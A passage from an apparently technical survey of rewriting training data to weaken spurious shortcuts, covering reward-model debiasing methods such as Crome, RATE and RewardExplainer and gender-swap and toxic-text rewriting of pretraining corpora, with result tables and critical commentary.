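Here w and l mark the winning and losing answers, and 1 and 2 mark the tied ones. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if its scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. Both versions of the paper print the second sum with the opposite sign. Minimising the printed formula would push tied answers apart, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

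In a published example, the user asks for a table showing two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter. Format and length are the usual examples of shortcuts, but format matters here because the user asked for a table. Gemini therefore decides what counts as a shortcut separately for each question. The example also qualifies the claim that Crome never edits spurious attributes, because Gemini degraded conciseness by padding the preferred answer with repetition. The resulting pair trains the reward model directly to penalize padding.

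### Why the ties are needed

Gemini's attempt to degrade clarity in the same example shows the problem that the ties address. Gemini deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests, which made the answer shorter and less complete as well as less clear. The rewrite still passed the check. The original is the preferred answer in this pair, so training on the pair rewards length as well as clarity. If upgrades usually lengthen answers and degradations usually shorten them, the new pairs will strengthen the length shortcut.

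Pairing two answers with an irrelevant question removes the reason to prefer either one. In one published example, two answers about the themes of an English Renaissance comedy are paired with a question about programming for two kinds of serial port. Neither answers the question, so they should tie even though one is longer, and a reward model that always rewards length will increase its loss on this pair.

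However, a model can also fit the ties by rewarding length only when an answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe this outcome for bullet points, which they say the ties teach the model to reward only if the content is relevant. In use, a reward model mostly compares relevant answers, so a model that had learned this rule would still favor longer ones.

The first version of the paper includes a theorem about the upgrades and degradations. The theorem assumes that each edit changes one causal attribute and no spurious ones. A spurious feature that is the same in both answers can't explain why one of them won, so the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The clarity edit breaks this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case that makes Crome's ties necessary.

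### Results on reward-model benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. reWordBench alters the same examples in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding typos. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that take both answers as input together. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data.

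| Test | Original data | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 63.9 | 73.1 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Compared with the model trained on the original data, Crome did slightly worse on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on the easier chat test, and better on all the other tests. ICD had also done slightly worse on its own kind of data and better elsewhere.

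Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations in reWordBench, but four of them account for nearly three quarters of the net gain in its average score. Three of the four add jailbreak instructions to harmful requests, and one swaps the usual format of mathematics answers. The median gain was 5.6 points. Crome scored 31 points lower than RRM on an alteration that appends the losing piece of code to the winning one and vice versa, so both answers contain the same code but only the first part runs.

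Results on other tests were also more mixed. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome's average lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it lost 3.3 points on difficult chat. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome averaged 63.6% and RRM 62.0%. Crome gained more than nine points each on factuality and safety, but scored lower on mathematics (61.8% against 66.1%) and on following precise instructions (31.9% against 37.5%). In both categories where it scored lower, it was also below the model trained on the original data.

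To test the length shortcut, Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome's accuracy on these pairs was 83.1%, compared with 68.6% for RRM and 65.3% for the ordinary model. This gap may not come from length alone, because the right response to a dangerous request is often a short refusal, and Crome improved most on safety.

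Language models trained with Crome's judgments still wrote long answers. The researchers had each reward model label preference pairs, then trained a language model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with Crome had the best length-corrected win rate, 59.9% against 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. But its answers were only about 4% shorter than those from the ordinary reward model, and its win rate without the correction was 78.5%. ODIN, a method that scores length and quality separately, cut the answers to about half the length, but its corrected win rate was only 41.5%.

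A reward model can also be used to pick the best of N answers. When Crome picked from two answers, 32.2% of attacks from WildGuardTest, a set of harmful prompts, succeeded, compared with 39.4% when it picked from 32. The other reward models did worse (41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary one), but all three picked harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from.

The ablations suggest that the choice of attributes matters more than the amount of data. Giving RRM 50% more data left its RewardBench score at 82.6%, while Crome scored 86.0% with two thirds of its usual data. Rewriting along five fixed features, including emoji use, length and formatting, worked clearly worse than using Gemini's attributes. Using a weaker rewriter, Gemma 3 27B, reduced the reWordBench score from 73.1% to 67.9%. The quality of the original data matters too. After training on 20,000 prompts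 from Skywork, a better preference dataset, Crome led RRM on reWordBench by only 1.9 points. Rewriting 600,000 responses cost about $120, compared with $300 to train RRM.

### Measuring a reward model by rewriting twice

Rewriting can also show what a trained reward model rewards, without changing the model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses rewrites to estimate how much an answer's score would change if one attribute of the answer changed and everything else stayed the same.

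The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect on the score is to compare the average score of answers that have the attribute with the average score of those that lack it. This estimate also includes the effects of anything correlated with the attribute. A better method is to have a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove the attribute, then compare the scores of the rewrite and the original. But the model also makes other changes, such as correcting spelling, and these affect the score too.

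RATE rewrites the answer a second time to reverse the first change, and compares the two rewrites. Let R be the reward and Re(y, w) the rewrite of answer y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The estimate for one answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

RATE averages these differences over all answers.

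Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for an agreeable tone and subtracts 2 for typos, and the rewriter always corrects typos. The scores for two invented answers could be:

| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, agreeable with typos | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer B, neutral without typos | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Comparing the originals gives 4 − 5 = −1, which wrongly suggests that an agreeable tone lowers the score. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −1 for A and +1 for B, an average of zero. Comparing each answer's two rewrites gives 6 − 5 = 1, which is the true effect.

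Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the off-target changes ξ must come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. Second, the reward must be a sum f(w, z) + g(ξ), where z stands for features that rewriting never alters. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

[f(1, z) + E g(ξ)] − [f(0, z) + E g(ξ)] = f(1, z) − f(0, z).

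The rewriter may make many off-target changes, as long as both rewrites contain the same ones on average.

### Evidence that the correction works

To test RATE on a case with a known answer, the researchers added typos to IMDb reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect its score. One such review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. As the share of misspelled words increased, both simpler estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

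A second rewrite does not restore the original text. The researchers had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reverse it back. If only sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but the distribution had shifted. In one example where the attribute was length, a short, casual answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened version of that scored 0.163. Most of the increase remained after the answer was shortened, so most of it probably came from the tidier writing.

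For several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of that comparison. RATE's estimate depends on how much GPT-4o changes the length when asked for a longer or shorter answer. If its shortened versions remain longer than the originals, RATE will understate the effect.

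### When the errors do not cancel

Off-target changes don't cancel if they accumulate with each rewrite. Suppose each rewrite makes a text more formal, which adds 0.5 to its score. If the true effect of an agreeable tone is 1, RATE estimates the effect as 1.5 for agreeable originals and 0.5 for neutral ones. The average is correct when the two groups are equally large, but it rises to 1.3 when 80% of the originals are agreeable.

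The first assumption also fails if the off-target change depends on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter might add a compliment and a useful fact when it makes an answer agreeable, and remove both when it makes the answer neutral. Only one of the two rewrites then contains the fact, so RATE counts the fact's effect on the reward as part of the effect of tone. The second assumption can fail if, for example, a reward model penalises typos only in long answers. A measurement on corrected text is then weak evidence of how the model treats length in uncorrected text.

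Some attributes don't apply to every text. One original answer, labeled negative despite having no clear sentiment, asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Another answer, also labeled negative, called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. The second rewrite called it disappointing and scored about half as much as the original. In such cases, RATE measures a contrast that the rewriter introduced. Reber and colleagues read samples to check for these cases, and use only datasets where the attribute is consistently well defined.

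### Scoring whether an edit was minimal

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's choices by editing the answers it scored. The system proposes a behavior that may have raised the score of the better-scoring answer. A language model then removes the behavior from that answer and adds it to the other, which should lower the first score and raise the second. Before editing, the language model quotes the passages that show the behavior so that it can limit its changes to them.

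Two judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini, scored edits for 50 pairs of answers on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the edit changed the intended behavior and preserved the rest. Edits that added a behavior averaged 9.60 from GPT-5 mini and 9.49 from GPT-4.1 mini, and edits that removed one averaged 9.32 and 9.19. Without the quoted passages, the averages for removal fell to 7.97 and 8.43, while those for addition hardly changed. GPT-5 mini had also written the edits, so GPT-4.1 mini's scores are the more independent evidence.

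High average scores can hide edits that changed more than intended. In one published example, the edit was supposed to add a question asking which type of wave the user meant. The original answer ended with an irrelevant question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", and the editor replaced it with the request for clarification. The reward rose from −4.2 to −1.7, but part of that increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

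Requiring success in both directions offers some protection without a second rewrite. If a behavior adds *a* to the score and the editor's polishing adds *d*, adding the behavior changes the score by *a* + *d*, and removing it changes the score by −*a* + *d*. Both edits have the expected effect only if *a* is larger than the size of *d*, so a behavior with no effect can't pass. Half the difference between the two changes is *a*, if the behavior and the polishing have the same effects in both answers. For one reward model, FsfairX, 48% of the explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed both tests, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o.

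### Putting the shortcut into the rejected answer

He and colleagues then used the explanations to find six shortcuts in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighboring topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. To weaken these shortcuts, they had GPT-4o add one to the rejected answer and leave the preferred answer unchanged, then trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such shortcuts, after this training and after training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

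| Reward model | Before | With ordinary data | With added shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, the rewritten pairs raised FsfairX's score by 1.7 points and lowered the other two by 1.3 and 0.4.

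The method could also overcorrect. Stating uncertainty often improves an answer, but in these new pairs the answer with added uncertainty always loses. Unlike ICD, RewardExplainer has no target for how many examples to change. In the published example of this shortcut, GPT-4o also added "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the prompt supports. The unsupported figure makes the answer worse in substance, so the pair teaches the reward model less about style than He and colleagues intended.

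*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) writes the shortcut into the rejected answer's reasoning and trains the language model directly, without a reward model. GPT-4o first writes sound reasoning, then rewrites it to follow a shortcut, such as by assuming that a doctor is male. The resulting 15,388 triples each contain a prompt, sound reasoning and shortcut reasoning. They cover social stereotypes, word overlap, length and the order of answers.

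Let Δ be the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives to the sound and the shortcut reasoning, multiplied by a constant. Averaging keeps long reasoning from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. The loss is

λ[−log σ(Δ)] + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − Δ)².

The first term resembles the usual preference loss and weakens once the model scores the sound reasoning higher. The second keeps increasing the margin until it reaches δ.

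The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 2 13B. CPO, another way of training on preferences, did best on average among the six alternatives.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | StereoSet | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.2 | 57.9 | 41.8 | 50.7 |
| CPO | 84.1 | 85.7 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| C2PO | 86.2 | 95.9 | 67.2 | 49.6 |

The HANS score is less impressive because Feng and colleagues also drew training triples from HANS. They did not draw any from StereoSet or WinoBias, which test social stereotypes. C2PO scored 3.2 points higher than CPO on StereoSet but did no better on WinoBias. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, C2PO matched CPO on both.

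### Double rewriting as training data

One way to apply RATE's correction to training pairs could be to train only on pairs in which both answers are rewrites. Crome compares an original with a rewrite, so the two can also differ in the rewriter's stylistic traces. Its design partly balances this difference, because each original pair yields up to five rewrites that lose and five that win before filtering. By contrast, the rewritten answer always loses in RewardExplainer's debiasing data, so the reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's stylistic traces. Having GPT-4o add a shortcut to the preferred answer, then remove it in a second rewrite, would give a pair of rewrites with similar traces.

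Crome could do the equivalent by degrading an answer, restoring it, and training the reward model to prefer the restored version to the degraded one. Spelling corrections and other changes that Gemini makes in both directions would then no longer distinguish the two versions, but changes that accompany the attribute still would. For example, restoring clarity to the answer about global warming would bring back the deleted explanation and make the answer longer again, so Crome would still need its pairs labeled as ties.

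The other way is to label the original and its restored version as a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore the rewriter's accidental changes. The first version of the Crome paper proposes this, citing RATE's findings as a reason. It also describes a related tie, in which Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. Ties of this general kind, which the paper calls causally aligned neutrals, gave the best result on reWordBench, 12.5 points above RRM. The irrelevant-question ties did best on RewardBench, and Srivastava and colleagues preferred them because the aligned answers did not match perfectly in content.

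Imperfect matches do more harm in training than in measurement. If one restored answer has lost a fact and another has gained one, the two errors can cancel in RATE's average. But when the pairs are labelled as ties for training, both train the reward model to ignore facts, so the errors add up. A second rewrite also can't recover a fact that the first one deleted, unless the rewriter sees the original again. It can also move the text further from real answers, a distance that CATO's bound penalises.

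Neither RATE nor Crome compares restored answers with originals as the preferred answer in a training pair. To do so, researchers could train one reward model on pairs of original and degraded answers, and another on pairs of restored and degraded versions of the same answers. Measuring both models with RATE, using a different rewriter, would show whether the second relies less on spelling, tone and length.

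## Rewriting gendered and toxic text before pretraining

The rewriters described so far change data used to train a model for a particular task. Before that stage, during pretraining, a language model learns to predict words in a large body of unlabelled text. If *he* appears near *engineer* more often than *she* does, gender helps the model predict the occupation, much as "nobody is" helps a classifier predict contradiction. Rewriting the text before pretraining can weaken this correlation. Because the text has no labels to keep or flip, the main danger is that rewriting makes it ungrammatical or false.

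### Swapping words from a list

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced the basic method. A script copies each sentence that contains a gendered word and swaps the word in the copy for its counterpart from a list of pairs such as *actor* and *actress*. The model then trains on both versions. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen" because *man* and *woman* are one of the 124 pairs on the list.

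Swapping gendered words from a dictionary often produces bad grammar. *Her* corresponds to *him* in some sentences and *his* in others, so the script has to analyse the grammar before it can convert "her teacher was proud of her". In Spanish and Hebrew, nouns, verbs and adjectives also carry gender endings, so changing only one word breaks agreement, as *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) points out. Words with two meanings cause other errors. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, found that a word list had changed "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" in one biography to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another, Anthony discovered programming after "teaching herself some Python", because the list did not include *herself*.

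A gender swap can be grammatical and still make a text false. If a text about Queen Elizabeth calls her *king*, the model learns something untrue about a real person. The 2018 paper's improved version therefore leaves a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person. This avoids the error but leaves most of a biography unbalanced. *It's All in the Name* instead swaps first names along with the other words, so Laura becomes Anthony. Neither rule prevents errors in statements that aren't about a particular person. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from an earlier survey in which the swap produces a man going through menopause.

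### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Most experiments of this kind use the same two tests. StereoSet offers three completions for a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more *soft/determined/fish* than boys". One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the contradicting one, and the ideal is 50. The language-modelling score is the percentage for which the model gives a meaningful completion a higher probability than the meaningless one. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), StereoSet has 16,995 items about gender, race, profession and religion.

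CrowS-Pairs compares two whole sentences, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. For models like BERT, which predict hidden words, it hides each word wᵢ of a sentence s in turn and adds up the results:

PLL(s) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | the rest of s).

The model prefers the sentence with the higher PLL, and the ideal score is again 50.

Both tests count how often a model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, but they don't measure how much higher. A model that rates every stereotyped sentence as very slightly more likely therefore scores 100, while a model with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and equally strong reversed ones in the other half scores 50.

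### Rewriters that learn from examples

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced the word list with a trained model they call the perturber. Over five months, 524 crowd workers wrote 98,583 rewrites, changing a person's gender, race or age and everything in the text that depended on it. The researchers made the perturber by fine-tuning BART, a model that turns one text into another, on these pairs of original and rewritten text. The perturber takes a passage, a word in it and a target such as "man", and writes the new passage. When a passage described a woman who "bent over to kiss her friends cheek", the perturber correctly changed "her" to "his", while a word-list tool wrote "kiss him friends cheek".

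FairBERTa was pretrained on RoBERTa's text after the perturber had changed one reference in each 256-token passage. The rewrites replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same. With 16 GB of text, the share of word-association tests that found a significant bias fell from 53.5% for RoBERTa to 40.0% for FairBERTa. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score barely moved (52.3 to 51.9), the race score stayed at 55.0, and the age score rose from 50.6 to 63.2. Both models averaged 83.3 on six language tasks.

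Tokpo and Calders wanted to avoid the cost of human rewrites. Their method, FairFlow, starts from a single pair of words, *she* and *he*, and has four steps:

1. A classifier trained on BERT's representations of the two words finds other gendered words in Wikipedia.
2. A second model separates the gender component of each word's vector from the rest, replaces it with that of the other gender, and finds the matching word.
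3. A script swaps the words in a text. One language model marks words that look out of place, and BART fills the gaps.
4. BART trains on the original and corrected texts, and learns to do the whole conversion itself.

They tested it on short biographies, using a BERT classifier to label each person's occupation as male-dominated or female-dominated. In the training data, only 12% of the people in one class were women. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of that class. It also shows the text's perplexity, a language-model measure of how natural the text is, with lower values meaning more natural text.

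| Training data | Perplexity | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 41.0 | 13.3 |
| Word-list swaps | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| BART trained on word-list swaps | 47.6 | 5.1 |
| FairFlow with a hand-made word list | 42.8 | 4.4 |
| FairFlow with its own word list | 39.9 | 5.7 |

Most of the improvement came from doing any swapping at all. Better grammar changed the gap by about a point either way, which could be chance with roughly 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the class. The third row shows that BART learned to repeat the word list's mistakes, so the quality of a learned rewriter is limited by the quality of its training pairs.

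Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, got round this by collecting German sentences that people had already written in gender-fair language and translating them into English and back. The translation models turned the gender-fair forms into masculine ones about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a rewriter to turn the translated sentences back into the originals. This also avoids having to write rules for words such as *Leiter*, which can mean a leader or a ladder.

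### Adding context to a swapped sentence

Even a correct swap can produce text unlike anything in the pretraining data. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (February 2026) tried to reduce this distribution shift. Their method swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then has Llama 3 8B rephrase each sentence with more context. It also estimates how uncertain the smaller model is about each sentence's meaning and drops the most uncertain 30%. They used the remaining sentences to fine-tune already pretrained models.

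| Model and training | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 60.0 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| BERT, swapping with context | 57.8 | 78.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, no further training | 63.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, swapping with context | 56.1 | 75.3 | 50.8 |

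The clearest result is that the added context recovered most of the language ability lost through plain swapping. The differences in stereotype scores are small, and the researchers chose the 30% cut-off by comparing results on these same tests. The filter also can't detect invented facts, because a false sentence can still be clear to the small model. The researchers suggest adding a fact-checking step.

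The comparison also shows why the language score matters. INLP, a method that erases gender information from a model's internal representations, gave BERT a nearly ideal stereotype score of 49.2. But its language score was 50.3, so the model chose the meaningful completion about as often as it would by chance.

### Small models as stand-ins for BERT

Testing changes to pretraining text takes a lot of computing because each change requires pretraining a new model. Pretraining BERT once takes over 500 GPU-hours. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced this to just over 30 GPU-hours by using a model from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on about as many words as a child hears by the age of 13. The competition's corpus of 100 million words includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. They measured bias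 as the average score on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and performance as the average score on three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

The researchers give three reasons for treating the small model as a substitute for BERT. The first is that bias and performance rise together, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models. With only nine models, the true BabyLM correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to above 0.95. The pattern also means that any change that makes a model worse at language may make it look less biased.

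They also compared the BabyLM corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training data. Male words outnumber female words in both (2.07% to 1.03% in the BabyLM corpus and 1.83% to 1.30% in the reconstruction). Toxic sentences are about three times as common in the BabyLM corpus (3.12% to 0.95%), so removing them might affect BERT less.

The third reason is the strongest. The researchers applied a range of existing debiasing methods to BERT and to the small model, and measured how much each method changed bias and performance. They then calculated a canonical correlation, which is the highest correlation possible between a weighted combination of the two changes in one model and a weighted combination in the other. It was 0.981 for the small model and 0.796 for a version of it trained for far longer. The paper describes about eight variants of these methods, and with so few, unrelated changes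 would typically give about 0.7. The 0.796 is therefore weak evidence, though 0.981 would rarely arise by chance.

Even with a correlation near 1, a method could reduce bias a lot in one model and a little in the other, because correlation does not depend on the size of the changes. The correlation also doesn't test the assumption behind the substitution, that the two models respond alike to changes in the pretraining text, because all these methods adjust a model that has already been pretrained. Trhlik and colleagues recommend the small models for exploration and say that promising methods still need testing on larger ones.

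### Swapped copies, perturbed text and their controls

Trhlik and colleagues then pretrained the small model from scratch on the original corpus and on six altered versions. They plot the results as curves and give no exact values for the changes in bias, so the table describes those changes in words.

| Change to the corpus | Extent | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added | corpus about 59% larger | clearly lower | slower at first, then nearly equal |
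| Control: random sentences duplicated | same increase | slightly lower | same loss |
| Demographic references perturbed | 84.9% of passages | lower than with swapped copies | slightly higher |
| Toxic sentences rewritten | 3.39% of sentences | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Toxic sentences deleted | 3.39% of sentences | clearly lower | slightly lower |
| Control: non-toxic sentences deleted | same number | smaller drop than deleting toxic ones | same loss |

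Every model trained for about 140,000 steps, which is 20 passes through the original corpus but fewer than 13 through the enlarged one. This may be why the model with swapped copies learned more slowly. The control had the same disadvantage and lost as much performance, but its bias fell much less, so weaker performance doesn't fully explain the drop in bias from the swapped copies. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds gave similar curves.

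The control duplicates random sentences, but the swapped copies all come from sentences with gendered words, so adding them also increases the share of text about people. A better control would duplicate those same sentences unswapped, to isolate the effect of the swap.

The researchers created the perturbed corpus with Qian and colleagues' perturber. They divided the text into passages of 128 tokens, picked a random word from a list of demographic terms and a random target, and tried other words if nothing changed. They left out age because age rewrites contained more errors. In one passage, the perturber changed Catherine to Cameron and *she* to *he* but left Joseph unchanged.

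Perturbation reduced bias more than swapped copies did. The researchers suggest that this is because it adds variety and covers more attributes. The wider coverage can explain little of the difference, because 79.0% of passages had a change of gender and only 5.9% had a change of race. Perturbation also replaces the original sentences, whereas adding swapped copies leaves every stereotyped sentence in the corpus beside its reversal. Replacement keeps the corpus at its original size, so the model trained on perturbed text had all 20 passes.

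About a third of the gender changes made the person non-binary or left the gender unspecified, usually by writing *they*. Such references are far less common in ordinary text. Using *they* removes gender cues without reversing them, and it makes some sentences ambiguous because *they* can also refer to several people.

Trhlik and colleagues say their result closely reproduces Qian and colleagues' finding with about 800 times less computing, but the match is less close than they say. FairBERTa's clearest gains were on word-association tests, which Trhlik and colleagues did not use on their small models. Its results on CrowS-Pairs, which both papers used, were mixed.

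### Rewriting toxic sentences or deleting them

To remove toxicity, the researchers used classifiers to find toxic or hateful sentences. They read 200 of these and agreed with the label for the vast majority. They then instructed Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each sentence to be "not toxic or hateful, without changing its meaning", and discarded the 0.42% that it could not fix.

Rewriting keeps information that deletion loses, and performance improved slightly. But bias fell much less than when the researchers deleted the sentences. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so a smaller corpus does not explain the difference in bias.

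Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus. A simpler explanation is that the prompt had Llama change the tone of a sentence but keep its meaning, and a sentence can be hateful because of what it claims as well as how it is worded. For example, "Women are too stupid to drive" could become "Women tend to find driving difficult", which would probably pass a toxicity classifier but still teaches the stereotype.

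Having Llama rewrite an equal number of harmless sentences, as an additional control, could separate the two explanations. If bias rose, Llama's own style or biases would be responsible. If bias stayed the same, the claims that survived rewriting would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence favors deletion over rewriting for reducing stereotype scores, at least when toxic text is only about 3% of the corpus. Deleting a much larger share would presumably hurt performance more.

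### Which associations to equalise

Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with *she* and 10 with *he*, and 100 sentences about menopause, all with *she*. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun's gender swapped gives 100 of each pronoun in both groups. Gender then no longer helps predict either topic, as ICD's criterion requires, although the correlation with nurses was largely social and the one with menopause mostly biological.

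Qian and colleagues accept this. They weaken all associations because, they argue, deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective. They also argue that research has no strict duty to copy the world as it is, so a counterfactual text could describe a non-binary person as the first human on the moon. They acknowledge that the rewrites can introduce factual errors. Their perturber turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor, keeping the references to her mother and Buckingham Palace, and they advise against using it on data for detecting misinformation. They also warn that changing the target group in hate-speech data can change the label.

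Others try to keep the rewritten text factually accurate. For *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models resolve pronouns, annotators discarded swapped examples that contradicted common knowledge, such as those that gave a historical figure the wrong gender. Tokpo and Calders noticed that ChatGPT often left the names of public figures unchanged when asked to swap genders. They count this as an inconsistency but add that it may keep the text more accurate. Qian and colleagues suggest using a separate system to recognise well-known people so that the rewriter can skip them.

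Such checks work for facts about individuals, but general facts are harder to check, partly because people disagree about which sentences are false. Some of Qian and colleagues' annotators asked about passages in which a person's gender had changed but the words for body parts had not. The researchers kept these passages to include transgender people. By the same reasoning, a sentence about a man in menopause can be true. But the swap makes the proportion wrong, because the corpus now implies that half the people in menopause are men.

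*GKnow* (2026), a benchmark on how factual gender and gender bias are entangled in language models, separates words that are gendered by definition, such as *nun* and *uncle*, from stereotypes. Many associations fit neither group neatly. For example, "most nurses are women" is both a stereotype about nurses and a fact about the workforce. A model needs this fact to answer questions about employment, but should not use it to guess a particular nurse's gender. Equalising the text weakens both uses, because it changes what the model can learn rather than how the model applies it. Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection to balancing away sensible defaults therefore applies here.

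The experiments don't measure how much knowledge is lost. FairBERTa and the small models kept their performance on tests of grammar, simple reasoning and short language tasks, but none of these tests measures recall of facts such as who reigned in Victorian Britain.

### Stereotype scores and behaviour in use

The bias tests also contain errors. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reported that annotators judged 80% of its own sampled examples valid, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) found gender items that were about something else, such as one contrasting a *young* and an *old* grandfather.

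They also compared the two tests' gender scores across a set of BERT-like models. The rank correlation was only 0.33. Correcting or removing flawed items raised it to 0.45. It reached 0.67 when they gave equal weight to four kinds of stereotype, because CrowS-Pairs mostly asks about roles and behaviour, and StereoSet more often about attitudes and personality. Their results include several models trained on gender-swapped text:

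| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original → swapped | StereoSet, original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, trained from scratch | 57.6 → 57.6 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 56.0 → 49.5 | 62.2 → 61.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 60.3 → 48.9 | 69.2 → 54.5 |
| ALBERT-large, trained from scratch | 50.3 → 56.0 | 62.2 → 56.6 |

Only RoBERTa improved clearly on both tests. ALBERT scored as less biased on StereoSet but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. Trhlik and colleagues average the two scores, which gives a steadier number but can hide such disagreements. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that a low bias score on one test does not prove that a model is fair.

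Even if the tests agreed, they would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. Parihar and colleagues measured this for BERT and GPT-2 by comparing how the models treated men and women in tasks such as classifying biographies. Adding context had improved most of the stereotype scores, but on these tasks it mostly did no better than plain swapping.

Qian and colleagues measured how often a classifier changed its answer when the perturber altered a person's gender, race or age. With the larger pretraining corpus of 160 GB, RoBERTa changed 4.7% of its answers and FairBERTa 3.6%. When the researchers perturbed only the much smaller fine-tuning datasets, RoBERTa changed 3.2%. FairBERTa with the same fine-tuning also changed 3.2%, so rewriting the pretraining corpus as well made almost no further difference. The same perturber wrote the training and test passages, so the test may understate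 how often all the models trained on its output change their answers.

FairFlow's biographies are the best evidence of fairer behaviour, because the classifier was tested on real, unedited texts about men and women, and the gap between them fell by more than half. But Tokpo and Calders rewrote the classifier's training data, not pretraining text. Trhlik and colleagues consider their small models too limited for advanced tests of this kind. A simple test might still be possible, such as fine-tuning each model on the same unaltered biographies and measuring the gap. This would show whether deleting toxic text or perturbing pronouns still helps after the model learns a task from biased data.

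## Rewrites that no longer match their labels

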